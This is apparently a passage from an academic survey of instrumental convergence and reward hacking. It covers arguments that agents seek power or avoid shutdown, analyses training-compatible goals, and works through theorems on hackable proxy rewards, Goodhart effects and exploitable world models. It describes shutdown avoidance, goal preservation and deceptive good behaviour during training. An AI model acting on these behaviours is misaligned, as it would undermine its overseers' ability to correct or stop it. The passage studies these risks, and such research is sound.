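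If every outcome's value also has the same average and a symmetric distribution, then in a single choice between two acts the agent is equally likely to prefer either, whatever their consequences. With three or more acts and normally distributed values, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose an act whose result is less random. Suppose one act has a guaranteed result, and two others each have two possible results decided by a coin toss. The guaranteed act is best 37% of the time and each coin-toss act 32%, because the value of a coin-toss act is the average of two random values, which is less often extreme than a single value.

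Gallow finds two more biases when the agent makes several choices in a row. First, the agent favours acts that allow more choices later. If it can take one of ten prizes, offered one per day, it will wait on the first day with probability 9/10. Second, the agent favours keeping its desires. Suppose it can keep its desires and choose between two prizes later, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. It keeps its desires with probability 2/3, since it must keep them to reach two of the three possible outcomes.

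But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards later choices then favours roulette.

Still, the disagreement with Tarsney is smaller than it looks. The table shows how often an agent takes the stronger of two positions when all values are independent and normally distributed.

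| Weaker position | Stronger position | Only results have value | Each pair of act and result has its own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | Choice of A or B | 75% | 67% |
| Equal chances of A, B and C | Any one chance raised to 1/2 | 100% | 60% |
| Equal chances of A, B and C | Any one of them for certain | 100% | 81% |

If acts count as part of the outcome, the agent is no longer certain to take the stronger position, but it still tends to, and the tendency is strongest for absolute power. The last column is an extreme case, in which the value of reaching A by one act is independent of the value of reaching A by another. Most goals that people would give a machine are mainly about results, so they fall between the two columns.

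*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires. It argues that an agent can abandon a goal without failing to take the means to any goal it has, so rationality doesn't require it to keep its goals. This may be correct about rationality in general, but Gallow's agent judges every option, including changing its desires, by the desires it has now, so the bias still follows from the calculation.

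### More resources than what?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any final goal would give a superintelligent agent a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this claim is incomplete until we say what the alternative is. Extreme resources are better than none for nearly every goal, but agents will rarely have to choose between those two. Choosing extreme over moderate resources would be dangerous, but many goals give an agent no reason to do it. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

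Sharadin distinguishes having more resources from trying to get them, even for a goal with no natural end, such as calculating digits of pi. Trying to get extreme amounts of resources is harder than trying to get moderate amounts, and may fail in worse ways.

Tarsney's framework compares pairs of options, and a decision tree can include the risk of failure. If taking extra resources had no downside, the goal of buying gum would give the agent no reason to refuse them. It might give a slight reason to take them, since the shop could be shut and money would help the agent find another. But if the extra resources raise its chance of success only from 99.9% to 99.99%, the agent won't accept more than about a 0.09% risk of failure to get them.

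So Sharadin's objection succeeds against the claim about almost any goal. It is less reassuring about open-ended goals such as maximising profit, which people have obvious reasons to give to machines. With these goals, the outcome depends on the chance that an attempt to gain extreme resources would succeed.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that a case for existential risk must show that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful, or even that agents will seek some of it, is not enough. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law, and so wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which may seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

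One informal argument for the stronger claim is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, whose goals differ from what people want. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The well-known failures also mostly involve simple systems, such as an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but instead put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see the dry ones. Language models understand instructions better than these systems do. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

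This is weak evidence about what an agent would do. GPT-4o is an old model, and Zhou and Ackerman's experiments showed that a model's answers about its preferences may not predict how it works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) also argues that a capable agent with misaligned goals would expect penalties for bad behaviour during training, so it would behave well and earn high rewards. Those rewards would strengthen its misaligned goals. If so, good behaviour in training doesn't show that an agent's goals are good, although we would still need to explain how the agent got misaligned goals.

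Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues prove results about staying operational and keeping options open, but only conjecture that agents will take resources from others. An agent might, for example, avoid shutdown to save the whales. The objection is correct. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power only partly answers it, because the result covers which positions an agent will pursue but not what the agent will do with its power or whether anyone else will lose theirs.

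Thorstad's most important objection is to counting permuted variants at all. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the variants of these values favour robbery, but the person didn't avoid them by luck. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the variants favour a crime, yet the person is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system that can learn values from reasonably good training may be very unlikely to end up with a permuted version of them.

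The best reply is that the random utility function describes what an observer knows, and we know much less about how training shapes an AI system's goals than about how people usually turn out. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI agents will have nearly random goals, but adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad has shown that these arguments don't establish a high risk, but we would need evidence about the goals that training produces to show that the risk is low.

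### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that an agent's goal fits its training, but that we don't know which of the fitting goals it has. They call a reward function training-compatible if the agent acts optimally for that function in every training state. For the agent trained with the coin always in the same place, "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" are both training-compatible.

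Suppose the agent enters a state it never saw in training, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to more unfamiliar states. Training didn't settle the rewards of these states, so Krakovna and Kramar permute the rewards among them and treat the resulting reward functions as equally compatible with training. The agent gets the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly.

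Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 12 once, each of nine rooms gives a reward of 1 per step, and γ = 0.9. Staying in a room forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so shutdown is better. If we swap the shutdown reward with that of any room, staying in that room is worth 120 and shutdown is worth 1. Each of the nine possible swaps produces a variant of the reward function that favours avoiding shutdown, so there are nine such variants for each one that favours shutdown. With n rooms of this kind, at least n/(n + 1) of the variants that favour either option over the other favour avoiding shutdown.

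Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions that the result depends on. One is that no reward is negative. If every state instead gave a reward of -1 per step, staying in a room would total -10 and shutting down only -1, so the agent would shut down. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new states to the training states. The argument seems to require, too, that the agent couldn't reach the new states during training. Otherwise, a large enough reward there would have made its training behaviour suboptimal, so some of the permuted goals would no longer be compatible.

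The most doubtful assumption is that training selects a compatible goal at random. Most compatible goals would be arbitrary outside the training data, but the agent in the coin experiment kept heading for the usual spot. This suggests that training tends to produce goals that carry over to new situations in a simple way. Such a goal may still give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. We can see this without counting variants, because an agent that wants to reach the end of the level can't do so once it has shut down.

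Turner, the lead author of the original theorems, has since questioned whether trained agents pursue reward at all. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish becomes better at noticing rubbish and more inclined to put it in the bin, but it need not care about the reward itself. It might even refuse to press its own reward button, because pressing it would change what it cares about. This would be an example of the bias towards keeping desires.

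Turner made this argument mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Turner also accepts that a language model may already be able to think about reward before reinforcement learning begins, in which case training could strengthen those thoughts. If Turner is right, the optimal policy for the training reward may be a poor guide to how a trained agent behaves, but the agent could still seek power to further whatever it does care about.

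*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the evidence for power-seeking comes from idealised models and reinforcement learning in small grids. It is not yet known whether the most advanced AI systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable. Most of the standard agents in Hudson's grid experiment avoided shutdown, as the theory predicts. But Hudson chose their goal, so the experiment doesn't show what agents do when training leaves their goals open.

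A more direct test would be to train many agents on the same tasks from different random starting points, and then give each a new choice between shutting down and going to one of n places where it could stay. If the share that avoids shutdown rises with n roughly as n/(n + 1) does, goals drawn at random are a good model of the aspects of the agents' goals that training doesn't determine. If the share hardly changes with n, something other than the number of options determines what the agents do.

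## Whether optimising a proxy must go wrong

People who train agents often can't write down the objective they want, so they train on a proxy, a stand-in that a program can compute. In one racing game, an agent trained this way steered its boat in circles to collect bonuses instead of following the track. This kind of failure is called reward hacking, and whether a proxy can rule it out depends on the class of objectives the proxy comes from.

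Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ with

J₁(π₁) > J₁(π₂) and J₂(π₁) < J₂(π₂).

The same definition applies to any two objectives. A tie under either objective doesn't count as a disagreement. An objective is trivial if it ranks all policies equally, and two objectives are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way.

In the two-choice example, let p be the probability of choosing L at A and q the probability of choosing R at B. The true return is p + 1.8q. Suppose the designer forgets the reward at A, so the proxy is 1.8q.

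| Policy | True return | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| LR | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| RR | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| LL | 1 | 0 |
| RL | 0 | 0 |
| p = 1, q = 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| p = 0, q = 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The proxy ranks some of the deterministic policies equally, but it never reverses the true reward's ordering of any two. It does reverse the order of the two randomised policies in the last rows, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair.

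### Why two Markov rewards always disagree somewhere

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stationary policies, two Markov rewards are hackable unless they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

The reason is geometric. Each policy in the example is a point (p, q) in a square. Policies with the same true return lie on a straight line, and so do policies with the same proxy score. The two lines through a point inside the square, such as p = q = ½, divide the square into four wedges. Moving from that point into one wedge raises both scores, moving into the opposite wedge lowers both, and moving into either of the others raises one and lowers the other. For example, lowering p by 0.3 and raising q by 0.1 lowers the true return by 0.12 but raises the proxy score by 0.18.

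The lines cross unless they coincide. If they coincide, either both scores rise in the same direction, so one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, or they rise in opposite directions, so any change that raises one lowers the other. In larger environments, the polytope of occupancy measures replaces the square and flat surfaces replace the lines. The argument still holds because expected return is linear in the occupancies.

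The result requires only that the set of policies contain a small region around one point, so it still applies if we consider only policies within some ε of the best, or only policies that pick one action with probability at least 0.99 in every state.

A reward for a narrow task is also hackable if we treat it as a proxy for everything its designer cares about. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before relying on it. But they also say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. A policy that solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though an agent is unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

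### A proxy that never reverses a preference

The theorem fails for objectives in general. Take an expected return J that isn't trivial, choose a constant c strictly between its lowest and highest values, and let the proxy be

K(π) = max(J(π), c).

If J ranks one policy above another, K either agrees or ties them, because replacing low values with c can't reverse an order. K isn't trivial, since some policies score above c. It isn't equivalent to J either. J varies continuously with the policy, so it takes many different values below c, and K ties all of them. With c = 1.5, the two-choice example gives 2.8 for LR, 1.8 for RR and 1.5 for both LL and RL. (An objective with only two values, such as the threshold objective, would be equivalent to its flattened version.)

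In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary of the paper, Skalse makes the same point with max(x, 0), which is flat below 0, and tanh(x), which rises everywhere. Neither function ever falls when the other rises.

The theorem does not apply to K because K is a non-linear function of expected return. K is constant on a whole region of the square but not everywhere, which is impossible for a linear function.

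The flattening has to come after the averaging. Suppose we instead raise any run's return that is below 1.5 to 1.5, and then average. RR has a higher true return than an agent that tosses a coin at both A and B (1.8 against 1.4), but a lower score on this new proxy (1.8 against 1.9). The new proxy is a trajectory-level objective, which means it is linear in the probabilities of the trajectories. In tasks of bounded length, the geometric argument covers any two such objectives, provided the agent may also toss a coin at the start to decide which policy to follow. So two objectives that satisfy the vNM axioms in such a task are hackable unless they are equivalent or one is trivial.

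There are exceptions for stationary policies when the task never ends. In the earlier room example, the objective that counts only staying forever never ranks two stationary policies in the opposite order to the discounted reward for being inside, yet it isn't a flattened version of that reward.

A flattened proxy is of little practical help, because it is safe only because it is built from J. A designer who could compute it would already know J for every policy that scores above c. If we replace J inside the maximum with the faulty proxy 1.8q, the guarantee no longer holds. RR then scores higher than the policy with p = 1 and q = 0.85 (1.8 against 1.53), though its true return is lower (1.8 against 2.53).

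K also gives a learner no guidance among poor policies. An agent that starts at RL gets a score of 1.5 whatever small change it makes. It could drift from LL to RL, losing all its true return, without any change in K. By contrast, the lower of J and c guides the agent up to c, then gives the same score to every policy whose J is at least c. This would suit a designer who can tell bad policies apart but can't reliably compare good ones.

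### When there are only finitely many policies

A finite set of policies has no interior, so two different linear objectives can rank its policies without reversing any of each other's preferences. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for nearly every finite set, any reward has such a counterpart. Their proof gradually changes the reward into its reverse, avoiding trivial rewards on the way. A preference must pass through a tie before it reverses, so the reward at the first tie ranks the policies differently from the original without reversing any preference. In the two-choice example, raising the reward for L at A from 1 to 1.8 ties LL with RR and leaves the other preferences unchanged, while raising it further would put LL ahead of RR.

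Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found that this theorem is missing a condition. The theorem fails if the occupancies of all the policies lie on one line, as they do for RL, LR and the policy that tosses a coin in both states. A reward can only rank these three in one order, in the opposite order, or as all tied.

Even when the set of policies is finite, it is easy to choose a proxy that fails. Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each room it cleans, and the rooms are an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen never reverses the true ranking of two deterministic policies. A proxy that also leaves out the bedroom can reverse it, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Even the first proxy fails if the robot can randomise, since it ranks cleaning only the attic,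 half the time, above always cleaning only the kitchen. Learning algorithms usually pass through randomised policies, so a guarantee for deterministic policies doesn't cover training.

### Goodhart's law as a path that hits a wall

Hackability means only that a bad change exists, not that training will make it. Goodhart's law describes what happens during optimisation: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed reward model in place of a human. They trained a second reward model on the fixed model's labels, then optimised against the second model. Too much optimisation can lower the score the fixed model gives.

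Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the two-choice example has γ close to 1, the proxy is 2p + q and the true return is 2p − q. The agent starts by making each choice by coin toss, and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Point on the path | p | q | Proxy | True return |
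|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Reaches the edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The directions in which the proxy and the true return rise fastest differ by about 53°. Any angle below 90° guarantees that the first stretch of the path improves the true return. But p can't exceed 1, so once it reaches 1 the path turns and raises only q, which lowers the true return. In larger environments the path reaches many such limits, and the true return can start falling at each turn. Later turns are riskier because the path moves further away from the direction in which the proxy rises fastest.

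So a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ should stop training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance, measured in occupancies, drops below sin θ times its initial rate. In the example, the proxy rises 45% as fast along the second stretch as along the first. This is below the threshold of 80% set by the sine of 53°, so the agent stops at the edge with a true return of 1.25. If the designer knew that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would be 34% and the agent could safely go on.

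The rule is conservative because it has to work for every true reward within the angle. For example, a true return of 0.4p + 2.2q is also 53° from the proxy, and stopping at the edge would leave that return at 2.05 when it could have reached 2.6.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environment, true reward and proxy in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Optimising the proxy made the true return rise and then fall in 19.3% of them. Almost all the pairs must have been hackable, so optimising a hackable proxy often doesn't cause such a drop. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, however. Drops were more common and larger when the angle between the two rewards was wider, and they were smaller for short-sighted agents. The number of states made no significant difference.

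Early stopping prevented every drop, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the agent can do as badly as it would without the rule.

The designer can instead maximise the lowest return among all the rewards within the angle. This minimum is a concave function of the occupancies, so every local maximum is global. The designer trains on this more general objective because the Markov reward is unreliable.

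Whether optimising a proxy goes wrong also depends on how large its errors can get. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the proxy as the goal plus an error and looks at the options with the highest proxy scores. Selecting harder keeps helping if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. If they are more common in the error, harder selection picks out options with large errors and can become useless or harmful.

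### Staying close to a safe policy

Laidlaw and colleagues give a less strict definition, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than a reference policy (*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, 2025). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a matching remedy that subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's occupancies. The penalised score gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

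The penalty can't always separate improvements from hacks. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy return of 10. A real improvement scores 12 at a distance of 4, and a hack scores 20 at a distance of 6. The improvement beats the reference policy only if the penalty's weight is below 0.5, but it beats the hack only if the weight is above 4, so no weight makes it the best of the three. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) checked for this conflict in several small grids, using ten training runs for each, and found that in many cases no weight worked.

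### How much a proxy has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that when a fixed proxy scores only outcomes, a more capable agent is more dangerous. A robot with random, untrained controls falls over and does no harm. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the performance of these two robots. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent performs catastrophically unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

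Suppose only one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is acceptable, and only the designer knows which ones are. A proxy that reliably ranks an acceptable outcome highest needs about 1,000 bits of information from the designer, and each choice the designer makes between two options supplies at most one bit. The flattened proxy avoids this problem because it is derived from J, which already contains the information.

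The conclusion depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are among those a proxy might rank highest. Thorstad's objection to permuted values also applies here, since the errors in a proxy learned from people may be much less arbitrary than those in a random one. The result also does not cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating a person, or proxies that designers keep correcting.

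### Errors in a learned world model

Even with the right reward, planning can go wrong if the agent's model of its environment is mistaken. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call two transition models exploitable if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because expected return is not linear in the transition probabilities. But in any finite environment, expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare the directions in which the two models' returns rise fastest at each policy. If these directions differ anywhere in a small region, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the region, the properties of such ratios mean that they agree for all policies, and the models are equivalent. So on any set of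 policies with an interior, two models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or one gives every policy the same return. The theorem on rewards is a special case. This version doesn't cover the flattened proxy either, because a ratio of polynomials can't be flat on one region and rise elsewhere.

For finite sets of policies, the guarantee for rewards has no counterpart, but the counterexample is harmless. It has three policies, one that always earns 1, one that always earns 0 and one in between, so every model ranks them correctly.

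Small disagreements are unavoidable, but their size has a limit. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for any state and action, measured as total variation distance. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the two models can't both prefer opposite policies by more than ε as long as 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11, which allows a discount factor of up to about 0.91. At γ = 0.9, the same model can be wrong in this sense by at most 0.83 out of a highest possible return of 10. At γ = 0.99, it can be wrong by about 50 out of 100.

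No tighter limit holds in general. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in some state until it leaves for good. One action keeps it there and the other has a 1% chance of taking it out, but the model swaps the two. At γ = 0.99, an agent that plans with the model earns about 50 instead of 100, although none of the model's probabilities is off by more than one percentage point.
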